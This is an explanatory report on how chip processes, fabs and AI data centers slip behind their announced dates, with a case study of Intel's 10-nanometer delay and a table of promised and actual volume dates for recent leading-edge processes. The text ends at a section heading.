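# Schedule slips in chip processes, chip factories and AI data centers, and what they mean for compute forecasts

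## From an announced date to working computers

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips in large data centers, and the total computing capacity is called "compute". To add compute, companies have to develop a process for making the chips, build a factory that uses it, design the chips, secure electricity, put up a data center and install the machines. Each of these projects has a promised date, usually public, and many finish late. Many forecasts of AI progress assume that compute will keep growing at its recent pace, so a run of late projects could make progress slower than those forecasts predict.

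### The chain

The path to working computers begins with a process node, a generation of chip-manufacturing technology. One example is N2, the 2-nanometer process of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. The "2-nanometer" in the name is not the size of any part of the chip. When engineers finish developing a process, they have a recipe for the factory and a set of rules for the customers who will design chips for it.

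C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and ramping up production now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). His example was A14, N2's successor, which TSMC plans to produce in volume in 2028. Minutes earlier he had said "more than five years" for much the same sequence, so the figure is approximate. As the market leader, TSMC also has some interest in telling rivals that there are no shortcuts.

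The recipe goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Estimates of how long a fab takes differ widely, largely because they start and end at different stages. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave two to three years for construction and another one to two to ramp up production. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. American fabs in the 2010s averaged 918 days. These figures leave out permits and preparation. The builder Exyte counts from permitting and design to the first wafers, and Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures as 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 for one very large plant in Taiwan.

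*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that building a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years, including time for permits. Re-equipping an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for delivery of the machines.

Before a fab can make an AI accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs, someone has to design it for the fab's process. Wei estimated that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, then one or two more to qualify it and bring it to high volume (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*). Much of that work can overlap with the development of the process. The finished processor dies then go through advanced packaging, which joins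 them to stacked memory in a single unit. Packaging is done in separate factories and has its own shortages. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

The chips can't run without electricity. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much as a million American homes. Its owner can generate power on the site or seek interconnection, which means the studies, agreements and works needed to connect a large user to the grid. For this step, Epoch AI gives a duration only for power plants. Large American plants have taken two to six years, and Epoch expects two to three for AI because it thinks strong demand will clear some of the usual obstacles. That estimate does not cover the wait for a grid connection.

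The building usually takes less time. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary large data center takes one to two years to build, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. For the biggest campuses, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though several of those end dates were still projections. A more recent overview, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

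The building provides floor space with power and cooling, but technicians still have to fit it out, install the racks and connect the chips into a running cluster. When Epoch AI uses satellite images to date this step, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if it cannot see cooling or power equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold.

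These durations can't simply be added together, because the projects overlap. Companies start building data centers while the chips that will fill them are still being designed. Because the projects differ in length, their delays affect the supply of compute in different years. By Wei's figure, a process that TSMC began developing in 2026 would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033. The compute that arrives in 2027 and 2028 will come almost entirely from processes that already exist or are close to production, and from fabs already standing or under construction. Over that period, delays are more likely to come from packaging, new chip designs, electricity and buildings.

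Data center delays can also affect chip production. Wei told investors that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. If enough data centers ran late, a careful manufacturer might well produce less.

### Several dates for one project

"Done" has more than one meaning at every link. These are the milestones that companies announce most often:

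| Project | Milestone | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | Risk production | The manufacturer makes early wafers on a process it has not yet fully qualified |
| Process node | Volume production | The manufacturer declares commercial quantity at acceptable yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work |
| Process node | First product on sale | Customers can buy something that contains the chip |
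| Data center | First building | One building is ready for computers; others may still be under construction |
| Data center | First power, or energization | The site, or part of it, receives the power to run its computers |
| Data center | Full capacity | The whole planned site can run |

A process often takes about a year to go from risk production to volume production. In January 2025, TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC had finished a small trial run on N2, with mass production due later that year. For A14, TSMC plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Press coverage tends not to separate these stages, and eeNews Europe complained that "2 nm" headlines often blur research, risk production and pilot lines.

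Even the start of volume production is an imprecise date, because the manufacturer decides when to declare it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production*, TSMC reportedly began high-volume manufacturing on N3, its 3-nanometer process, in early September 2022, and held its formal ceremony only after it had produced and tested the first batch. The declaration is also little guide to how much the manufacturer is producing. In the second quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for N3.

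Data centers open in stages, and companies often leave these stages out of their announcements. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027. A headline could have used either date, though they are eighteen months apart. Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its clusters come online.

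Owners and analysts measure a data center by the power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). They count either the computing equipment alone (IT power) or the whole site, including cooling (facility power). Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. Owners and analysts also measure data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match the combined peak speed of the site's chips.

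The date a campus reaches one gigawatt can depend on whether the figure refers to facility power or IT power. At Epoch's typical ratio of 1.3, a campus with one gigawatt of facility power has only about 770 megawatts for computers, so it reaches one gigawatt of facility power first. Outside estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) says its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. All of these figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

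### How to score a date

A slip is the time between the first publicly promised date for a milestone and the date the owner reached it. A pull-in is a change by the owner to an earlier promised date. TSMC uses the term in much the same way. Wei said in April 2026 that the company was trying to "pull in" equipment and bring its construction schedule forward to meet demand for AI chips. Even after a pull-in, the slip is measured from the first promised date. If a factory's date moves from 2026 to 2028 and then back to 2027, the last change is a one-year pull-in, but a factory that opens in 2027 is still a year late.

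The starting point matters because revised dates are easier to meet, and measuring from the latest revision makes nearly everything look on time. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) measured overruns from the cost estimate at the formal decision to build. Where that estimate was missing, they used the nearest reliable one, which was typically later. They note that later estimates are often more accurate and so lead to smaller overruns, though they estimate that this lowered their results by only about 1%. They studied costs, not schedules, but the same logic applies to dates.

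A changed milestone does the same damage. In an invented example, a company promises in 2024 that a data center will have 1,000 megawatts running by June 2026. In 2025 it starts writing "first power by June 2026" in its press releases. In June 2026 it switches on one 100-megawatt building and announces that the project is on schedule. The other nine buildings follow, and the site reaches 1,000 megawatts in December 2027. The company met the first-power date it set in 2025, but it reached full capacity eighteen months after the date it promised in 2024.

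So the rule is to compare the first public date for a milestone with the date it was reached, and to count cancelled and unfinished projects separately. A cancelled project has no completion date and therefore no slip, but leaving it out without saying so makes the average look too good. An unfinished project that has passed its announced date has slipped by at least the time since then. The rule does not settle which projects to count, and analysts disagree about that for data centers. It also cannot measure a slip to within a few weeks if the company promised only "2026".

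The first dates announced for projects tend to be too early. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own tasks to take less time than similar tasks have taken, even when they know how long those took. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2022) distinguishes this honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly give a low estimate to get a project approved. He expects misrepresentation to outweigh optimism in very large projects, where political and organizational pressure is greatest.

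It is unclear how far this applies to chips and data centers. Much of the evidence he cites comes from transport projects, whose backers need government approval only once. A chipmaker has to win the same customers again for every generation, and it loses some of their trust when it misses a date. But an early date may help a company attract investors or discourage a rival, so the temptation exists here too.

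### Why dates move

A date can move for five quite different reasons:

1. The technology does not work yet. Engineers cannot get enough good chips from each wafer, as happened with Intel's 10-nanometer process, and more money or more builders may not help.
2. Execution is slow. The design is sound and the materials are there, but the work takes longer than planned. A modern fab can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, by Semiconductor Digest's account, which leaves plenty of room for this.
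3. Supplies or workers are missing. The machines for a fab may arrive late, or a finished chip may have to wait for packaging.
4. Permission is withheld. VerWey describes the special permits that fabs need for their chemicals and gases, which can delay operations or even halt them.
5. The owner chooses to wait, because demand, money or strategy has changed.

Four of the five reasons for delay are failures to deliver on time, whoever is to blame. In the other case, the owner chooses to wait. When analysts asked in July 2026 for the timetable of TSMC's additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, Wei answered that it "will depend on the market situation". He also said that he does not take his customers' combined demand figures at face value, since every chief executive has to be aggressive. A manufacturer that thinks this way will sometimes delay a factory it could build.

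It is often hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies. Epoch AI saw in satellite images that Microsoft had paused construction on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, but such images can't show whether the owner lacked parts, permits or interest. Companies also prefer to describe a delay as a decision. The reason doesn't change how much compute is available that year, but it does affect what happens next. An owner who paused by choice can restart when demand returns, while a process that yields too few working chips stays late until somebody fixes it.

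## Intel's 10-nanometer process

Intel, the American company that made most of the world's PC and server processors in the 2010s, first promised 10-nanometer chips for 2015 but did not sell them in volume until 2019. The main cause was poor yield, meaning that too few of the chips on each wafer worked, and this took Intel's engineers years to fix. Investors asked about the problem repeatedly, so the changed dates and some of the reasons are public. The chips were general-purpose processors, but AI accelerators go through similar steps in a fab, and defects ruin a larger share of them because they are usually larger.

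### The dates

Intel had a strong record when it promised its 10-nanometer process. Shilov (2018), in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, lists a new Intel process every two years from 1999 to 2011. In May 2012, bit-tech's *Intel details 10nm, 7nm, 5nm process roadmap* (2012) reported that the generations after 14 nanometers would arrive from 2015. Mark Bohr, who directed Intel's process architecture group, repeated the date at a conference that September, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). Merritt (2012), who spoke to Bohr after the talk, wrote "2015 or later" in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*, so the promised date may have been less firm than the headlines suggested.

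The 14-nanometer process then took three years instead of two, and the date for its successor moved to 2016. In February 2015, *Intel confident it can shrink to 7nm in 2018 without EUV* (De Maesschalck, 2015) still gave 2016 and reported Bohr's view that the pilot line was coming along well. Five months later, Intel pushed the date back again. In the *Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the first 10-nanometer product, Cannon Lake, would launch in the second half of 2017, by which he meant "millions of units and large volumes" rather than samples. He also said that customers wanted Intel to be predictable, and that this mattered as much as reaching the leading edge.

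Intel missed 2017 as well. According to Shilov, it showed a working Cannon Lake computer that January and promised the chips for late in the year. In December its engineers presented the process at IEDM, a major chip technology conference, but James (2017) noted that analysts still had no product to take apart. Intel said in January 2018 that it had started shipping Cannon Lake in small volumes, but would not name the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Has Banner Quarter, Announces 10nm Systems Available In 2019, Stock Tumbles* (2018) described the chips as low-end dual-core parts, available only in China, with graphics disabled. In June, TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reported finding one in a Lenovo laptop.

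This token shipment allowed Krzanich to tell analysts in April 2018 that Intel was already shipping 10-nanometer products. On the same call, he moved volume production from the second half of 2018 into 2019 and declined to say which half of that year (*INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018). Intel (2018) confirmed the change in its written results that day. In July, interim chief executive Bob Swan promised that computers with 10-nanometer chips would be in shops for the 2019 holiday season, and chief engineering officer Murthy Renduchintala said data center chips would follow "shortly after" (*INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018).

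Intel kept its promise about PCs. In July 2019, it announced that it was shipping Ice Lake, a 10-nanometer laptop processor, and expected systems using it to be on sale in volume for the holidays (Intel, 2019). In its results for the previous quarter, Intel had called Ice Lake its "first high-volume 10nm" processor, implicitly admitting that Cannon Lake had not been a high-volume product (Intel, 2019).

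The server chips took longer. A list of launches in *What happened to Intel's Core roadmap during the 10nm debacle?* puts the Ice Lake server chips in 2021, but this evidence is weaker because the list comes from a forum member, Xebec.

The size of the slip depends on the milestone and on which promise counts:

| Milestone | Promised date | Date reached | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chips shipped | 2015 (promise of 2012) | By January 2018 | Two to three years |
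| Products in volume | 2015 (promise of 2012) | Second half of 2019 | About four years |
| Products in volume | Second half of 2017 (promise of July 2015) | Second half of 2019 | Two years |
| Products in volume | 2019 (promise of April 2018) | Second half of 2019 | None |
| Server chips | Shortly after the 2019 holidays (promise of July 2018) | 2021 | About a year or more |

The fairest estimate of the delay is about four years, counting from Intel's first public date to when ordinary customers could buy the chips in quantity. In 2012 Bohr did not distinguish first shipments from volume shipments, but an Intel launch normally meant volume. Counting from 2016 instead gives three years. Shilov says Intel had planned on the second half of that year, while Electronic Design's *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process* (2018) gives the first half.

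### What Intel tried to build

Intel wanted its 10-nanometer process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimeter as its 14-nanometer process. It had aimed for a 2.4-fold increase with the 14-nanometer process, and Krzanich said that other manufacturers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2. He called the new target almost 10% more aggressive than Intel's previous one and perhaps 20% more aggressive than the industry's, but by his own numbers the differences were 12.5% and at least 35%.

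Smaller features could deliver only part of this increase in transistor density. According to TechInsights, Intel reduced the spacing between gates, the parts that switch transistors on and off, from 70 to 54 nanometers, and the spacing between the finest wires from 52 to 36 nanometers. Together these reductions allow about 1.9 times as many transistors in the same area. The remaining factor of about 1.4 had to come from a tighter layout.

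WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) describes two such changes. Intel used a single inactive gate to separate neighboring blocks of circuitry, and placed electrical contacts directly above the working part of the gate rather than off to the side as in earlier processes.

The printing equipment also made the finest features hard to produce. To print a pattern, a machine called a scanner shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. Intel's scanners used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. One exposure with this light can print lines about 80 nanometers apart, which was the finest wire spacing in Intel's 22-nanometer process. Lines much closer than that blur together.

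Multiple patterning gets around this limit by making one layer in several passes. In the version Intel used for its finest layers, machines print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the original line. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, which doubles the number of lines and halves their spacing.

Doing this once lowers the limit from about 80 nanometers to about 40, which was enough for the 52-nanometer wires of the previous process. For 36 nanometers, Intel had to do it twice, which is called quadruple patterning. WikiChip Fuse reports that Intel used it for two layers of wiring and for the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors. Some layers also need extra exposures to cut the lines into shape. Krzanich said some features took four, five or even six layers of patterning.

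Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print such lines in far fewer passes. Intel planned the process without it because EUV machines were years late and not yet ready for mass production. In 2012, Bohr told Merritt that quadruple patterning was "still economical".

Each extra pass is another chance to damage the chip. A particle can land on the wafer, an etch can go too deep, or a new mask can sit a few nanometers out of line with the pattern below. As a hypothetical example, if each pass left 99% of the chips unharmed, a chip with ten critical layers would have a 90% chance of surviving with one pass per layer and a 55% chance with six.

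The extra passes also keep each wafer in the factory longer, because it has to queue for each machine and go through it again. This raises the cost and makes problems slower to fix, since engineers often can't tell whether a fix has worked until the test wafers are finished.

Intel changed the materials too. As the contacts between transistors and wires get smaller, their electrical resistance rises. Intel replaced the tungsten in these contacts with cobalt and also used cobalt for the lowest layers of wiring, according to WikiChip Fuse. TechInsights also found ruthenium in the wiring, and described the use of each metal as a first.

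With this many changes at once, faults are hard to trace. If a contact on a test chip doesn't conduct, the mask may have been slightly out of place, the cobalt may have left a gap, or the etch for the new contact position may have stopped too early. All three look much the same in an electrical test.

Engineers would usually undo one change and compare the results, but these changes depend on each other. A larger contact, for example, might be easier to fill with metal but would no longer fit the layout. Any repair can also disrupt a step that used to work. Latimer (2018) points out in *In Intels Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* that Intel would have to restart its testing and quality assurance after any significant change to the process.

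### How slow learning becomes a long delay

A simple formula connects defects to yield. Defect density, D, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimeter of wafer, so a chip of area A has A × D of them on average. If the defects land at random, the share of chips with no defects at all is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

At a defect density of 2, a chip of 1 square centimeter has a yield of about 14%. At 0.1, its yield is about 90%. For a chip of 8 square centimeters, roughly the size of the processor die in Nvidia's H100, the formula gives a yield of only about 45% at 0.1 and about one working chip in nine million at 2. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large chips work than the formula predicts, but their yield is still much lower than that of small chips.

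This is a good reason to start a new process with small chips, and Intel planned to make its PC processors before its larger server processors. Manufacturers can also sell a chip with a faulty part switched off, which may be why Cannon Lake had no working graphics.

Engineers reduce the defect density by finding the causes of defects and removing them. A common way to model this is to assume that the density falls by the same percentage every month:

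D(t) = D₀ × exp(−t/τ)

Here D₀ is the starting defect density, t is the time since then, and τ is the time constant, which is how long defects take to fall by about 63%. A tenfold reduction takes 2.3 time constants, or about nine months if the time constant is four months. If the engineers learn half as fast, the time constant is eight months and the same reduction takes about eighteen months.

The difference is hard to see from one month to the next. Defects fall by 22% a month at the faster rate and by 12% at the slower one. After six months, the yield of the 1-square-centimeter chip rises from 14% to 64% at the faster rate and to 39% at the slower one. It reaches 90% after one year at the faster rate and after two years at the slower one. At either rate, an executive could truthfully tell investors the whole time that yields were improving.

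Krzanich said something close to this in April 2018, when he reported that yields were improving but that the rate of improvement was "slower than we anticipated". If a company sets its launch date by how fast it expects yields to improve, slower improvement delays the launch even if yields rise every month.

The rates in this example are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with Intel's own. Holt's (2014) investor presentation, *Intel Continues to Deliver the Benefits of Moore's Law*, showed yield trends for the 14-nanometer process as lines without a scale.

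The delay in the example is also only nine months to a year, far less than Intel's four years. Intel's engineers must have learned much more slowly than planned, or stopped making progress for long periods. This can happen when defects come from the way a step works and not from stray particles, because such defects persist until engineers redesign the step. Krzanich's statement that Intel had defined improvements that would take time to put in place and qualify fits this explanation.

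### What Intel admitted and what outsiders inferred

In April 2018, Krzanich blamed the delay on an overly ambitious density target ("we bit off a little too much") and on the large amount of multiple patterning the process needed because it came just before EUV. He insisted that the transistors worked, and he rejected an analyst's suggestion that the design libraries, the standard building blocks for chip designers, might be flawed.

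In July, after Krzanich had left the company, Renduchintala repeated the density target but said the difficulty was in delivering "all the revolutionary modules" it required. A module is a group of manufacturing steps that makes one part of the chip, so this explanation covers more than patterning. Renduchintala did not say which modules were causing trouble.

Both men also presented the timing as partly a choice. Intel had improved the performance of its 14-nanometer products by more than 70% since their launch, so it could wait until 10-nanometer chips were cheaper to make. But Krzanich also said that Intel would increase production as soon as yields were good enough, which points to the faulty process as the main cause of the delay. Waiting was easier because the 14-nanometer chips were still selling well, which left Intel little reason to sell expensive new ones.

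Outside analysts tried to identify the faulty steps. Latimer suspected the new metals and the quadruple patterning, among other things, but said he could only speculate. Intel's statements don't show whether cobalt or patterning did more harm.

The yield figures in circulation are rumors. SemiAccurate, a technology news site, wrote that early yields were in single digits even for chips that only partly worked. It named no source for this figure, which appeared in an article explaining why its earlier report that Intel had cancelled the process was wrong.

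### What the delay cost

In a 2014 presentation, Holt claimed that Intel had brought major transistor improvements into volume production 3 to 3.5 years before its rivals, though some of the rivals' dates were projections. In July 2015, Krzanich told investors that the new 2017 date would not change this lead much. By April 2018, he conceded that the density gap was narrowing "a bit" but still claimed overall leadership.

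In May 2018, Electronic Design reported that TSMC had announced volume production on its 7-nanometer process, which analysts expected to compete closely with Intel's 10-nanometer process despite the smaller number. It quoted Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst, who wrote that Intel's manufacturing advantage was disappearing. Intel's slip of about four years had erased the whole lead it had claimed.

AMD, Intel's chief rival in PC and server processors, benefited most from the delay. It has other companies make its chips. CRN's *Intel Says Next-Gen 10nm CPU Not Coming Until Holiday 2019* reported that a senior AMD executive called the advantage "unexpected". AMD planned to release 7-nanometer chips for servers in 2019, before those for PCs. Intel planned to release its 10-nanometer PC chips first, so it would be behind for longest in data centers.

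The financial damage was modest at first. In July 2018 Intel raised its revenue forecast for the year to a record $69.5 billion. But the delay reduced profit margins, and Swan said that Intel had bought 10-nanometer equipment it had not yet put to use. Latimer guessed that Intel had invested more than $10 billion in the process.

Intel could also limit the waste. Krzanich said that about 80% of Intel's equipment could move to the next process or back to the previous one, so the company could shift capacity to 14-nanometer chips while it waited. He used the same figure to explain why Intel would not skip 10 nanometers and go straight to 7. He said that what the engineers learned on one process would help with the next, and that he did not expect similar trouble at 7 nanometers, but that process was late too.

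Customers kept getting better processors during the delay, from Intel's improved 14-nanometer process and later from AMD. So the industry as a whole lost less computing power than you would expect from Intel's four-year slip. That depended on TSMC having a comparable process ready at about the right time.

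## Promised and actual dates for leading chip processes

Intel's four-year delay at 10 nanometers was unusually long. Among ten other leading processes since about 2014, five entered volume production on time, three were less than a year late, one was at least two years late, and one never reached customers. TSMC, which makes most AI accelerators, met all four of its dates, while Intel missed all of its own.

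### The table

Chipmakers often give only a year or half-year as the promised date, so the slips below are measured from the end of that period. For example, a process promised for "2025" is on time if volume production starts by 31 December 2025.

| Process | First promised volume date | Declared volume date | First product on sale | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | Fourth quarter of 2013 | 2014 | Autumn 2014 | Under a year |
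| Intel 10 nm | 2015 | Second half of 2019 | Second half of 2019, in volume | About four years |
| Intel 7 nm, later Intel 4 | 2018, then 2021 | 2023 | December 2023 | About five years, or two from the later promise |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Dropped in 2024 | None | None to measure |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | January 2026 | Under a year |
| TSMC N7 | First half of 2018 | Second quarter of 2018 | September 2018 | None |
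| TSMC N5 | First half of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 | October 2020 | None |
| TSMC N3 | Second half of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | September 2023 | None |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2026 | None |
| Samsung 3 nm | 2021 | June 2022 | By mid-2023 | About six months |
| Samsung 2 nm | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Early 2026 | None |

The companies themselves declared nearly all of these volume dates. The first promised dates are less certain, especially for N7, N5 and Samsung's processes, because an executive may have mentioned an earlier date at a conference. If so, a process listed here as on time was actually late.

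The sample is also very small. A company with a 50% chance of meeting each date would meet four in a row about 6% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so about 41% of the time. TSMC's record is therefore good evidence that it meets its dates more reliably than Intel, but weak evidence that its next process will be on time.

### Intel before and after 10 nanometers

Intel's trouble began one generation earlier, with its 14-nanometer process. In October 2013 it moved the start of production from the last quarter of that year to the first quarter of 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Broadwell Chip Release Pushed Back to 1Q 2014*. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, blamed defect density. In The Register's *Krzanich* (2013), he said that engineers add fixes in groups, sometimes six or seven at a time, and run them through the process, and that one group had improved yields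 less than Intel expected.

A one-quarter delay in Intel's 14-nanometer production became a longer delay for customers. In *Intel's defective production process will delay the release of Broadwell*, PC Gamer moved its estimate for the first 14-nanometer products from spring 2014 to that summer at the earliest. They reached shops in the autumn.

Intel's 7-nanometer process fell years behind schedule. In February 2015, De Maesschalck reported that Intel was confident of reaching 7 nanometers in 2018. By 2019, Intel was promising a first product for 2021. In July 2020, it told investors that yields were about a year behind its internal target and moved its first 7-nanometer PC processors to late 2022 or early 2023.

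A year later Intel renamed the process Intel 4 and promised to have it ready for production in the second half of 2022, for products shipping in 2023 (Intel, 2021). Meteor Lake, the first of these products, went on sale in December 2023. Intel met the 2021 promise only because it had already postponed the date twice.

That promise was part of "five nodes in four years", Pat Gelsinger's plan for Intel to catch up with TSMC. Gelsinger had become Intel's chief executive in February 2021. The most ambitious step was 20A, due to ramp up in 2024. Intel said it would combine the company's first new transistor design since 2011 with an industry first in power delivery.

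The transistor change replaced upright silicon fins with thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control of the current. TSMC calls these nanosheet transistors, and Intel calls its version RibbonFET. The power change, called backside power delivery, moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires.

No 20A product went on sale. In September 2024, Intel (2024) announced that it was moving engineers from 20A to 18A sooner than planned, presenting this as a benefit of 18A's early success. Centrum.cz's *KeyBanc* (2026) treats the same decision as a cancellation. Both descriptions are fair. The work on 20A was not wasted, because 18A is a refinement of it, but anyone who had planned a chip around 20A had to find another process.

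Intel had promised 18A for early 2025. In the September 2024 statement it described the process as "healthy, and yielding well". Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, later called the yields he found "horrible". He put yields at roughly 70% in November 2026, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). The launch dates support Tan's account better than Intel's earlier statement, though a new chief executive has a reason to describe what he inherited in bleak terms.

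Intel began volume production in late 2025 and had launched the first 18A processors by January 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026). Centrum.cz reports that supply was little more than sample quantities for months afterwards. By April, Intel described these chips as in "full volume" (*1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Intel later gave firmer signs of recovery in its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, reporting that second-quarter 18A output was about 25% above target and that it had cut the cost of its main 18A processor by roughly half since January.

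### What blurs the record

Name changes make it harder to track a process from announcement to release. Windows Central's *Intel's new roadmap reveals plans through 2025* (2021) reports that Intel renamed the third version of its 10-nanometer process Intel 7 and its 7-nanometer process Intel 4. The change was partly justified, since the old numbers made Intel's processes look further behind TSMC's than they were. But a record that starts with the new names leaves out the missed dates of 2018 and 2021.

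A manufacturer can also meet a date and then relax the specification. TSMC started N3 on time, but the first version was costly and difficult to make, and few customers other than Apple used it. Most waited for N3E, which needs fewer EUV steps and packs transistors slightly less tightly. For those customers, the more useful date is late 2023, when TSMC began producing N3E in volume, about a year after N3.

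"Volume production" need not mean many customers either. Samsung said it had started 3-nanometer production in June 2022, ahead of TSMC and with the newer type of transistor. Outside analysts first identified one of these chips about a year later, in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. Mining chips are an easier first product because they are small.

Samsung's 2-nanometer process has a similar problem. Samsung says it was on time, and used it for a processor in its own phones. But *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* (Liang, January 2026) reported that yield gaps had left TSMC as the only supplier to outside customers. Companies that want to order AI accelerators therefore can't yet get Samsung's process at a workable yield.

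The table lists 20A as cancelled, but it omits other cancelled processes because it covers only the three companies that kept developing leading-edge processes. For example, GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, stopped work on its 7-nanometer process in 2018 and gave up leading-edge development. Leaving out such cases makes the industry look more reliable than it was.

These choices change how many processes count as on time. If N3 counts as delivered only once N3E arrived, and Samsung's 2-nanometer process only once it served outside customers, three of the ten were on time. If Intel 4 is judged against its 2021 promise and the other two stay as they are, six were. Intel's 18A could also move from "under a year" to "over a year" if volume production means the full volume of April 2026.

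### Why N2 was on time

TSMC's N2 is the best recent example of a difficult process that arrived when promised. The company had given 2025 as the date since 2021, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) concluded that it had met its original roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reported that TSMC announced the start of production by updating a web page, without issuing a press release.

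TSMC says that N2 started with "good yield", but gives no figure. N2's sales are better evidence of its yield. They rose from 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report with a transcript of the October earnings call. N3 had reached 6% at the same stage, three quarters after its start. TSMC also expects to more than double the N2 family's yearly capacity in 2027, which would be expensive if yields were poor.

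Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) gives a target for N2's first-year output about 45% above N3's. Borecraft is a small blog, and it warns that estimates of N2 capacity at the end of 2026 range from about 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month.

One common explanation is that TSMC changes one major thing at a time. N2 introduced the company's first nanosheet transistors but kept the power wires on the front. TSMC left backside power for A16. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes A16 as essentially N2P, an improved N2, with backside power added. If N2 had yielded badly, TSMC's engineers would have had fewer possible causes to investigate than Intel's did with 20A.

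Intel also tried to separate the two changes, which weakens the contrast somewhat. In 2023 it tested backside power on a chip that still used its older fin transistors. It then had to make backside power and the new transistors work together in one product, and 18A was late.

N3 is a problem for this explanation, which implies that N3 should have been easier than N2 because TSMC kept its familiar fin transistors. N3 was on time, but its later progress was slow. TSMC expected it to reach the company's average profit margin only in the second half of 2026, almost four years after production began. Margins depend on prices and equipment costs as well as yield, but the slow improvement is consistent with N3 being hard to make economically. Keeping the old transistor didn't help enough when TSMC was pushing it close to its limits.

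Smaller steps in density look like a better explanation. TSMC is aiming for about 1.2 times the chip density of N2 with A14, its next full generation, while Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of the previous process with its 10-nanometer process. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because TSMC's is for a mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, but Intel was clearly attempting a larger step. For the densest memory cells, Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports gains of only 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2.

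TSMC also works with customers well before production so that their designs are ready when the process is. This probably shortens the wait for the first product, but Apple was an early customer for N3 too, and its first N3 phone came out nine months after TSMC's production ceremony. Location does not distinguish the two cases either, because TSMC kept both processes near its researchers in Taiwan, as it does with each new process.

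Another possibility is that TSMC's promises are easier to keep because its dates often cover a wide period. It promised N2 for "2025" and N3 for "the second half of 2022", and declared each in production in the last quarter of its period. A promise of "early 2025" would have left less room for delay. TSMC does not seem to allow itself more lead time than Intel, since both companies usually name a date three or four years ahead.

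TSMC has also lengthened the time between generations. N5 followed N7 by two years, N3 followed N5 by more than two and a half, and N2 followed N3 by about three. A14 is due about three years after N2. These longer intervals are not slips, because TSMC announced them in advance. But a forecaster who assumes a new TSMC process every two years will be wrong even if TSMC meets every date it announces.

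### The tool that was late for everyone

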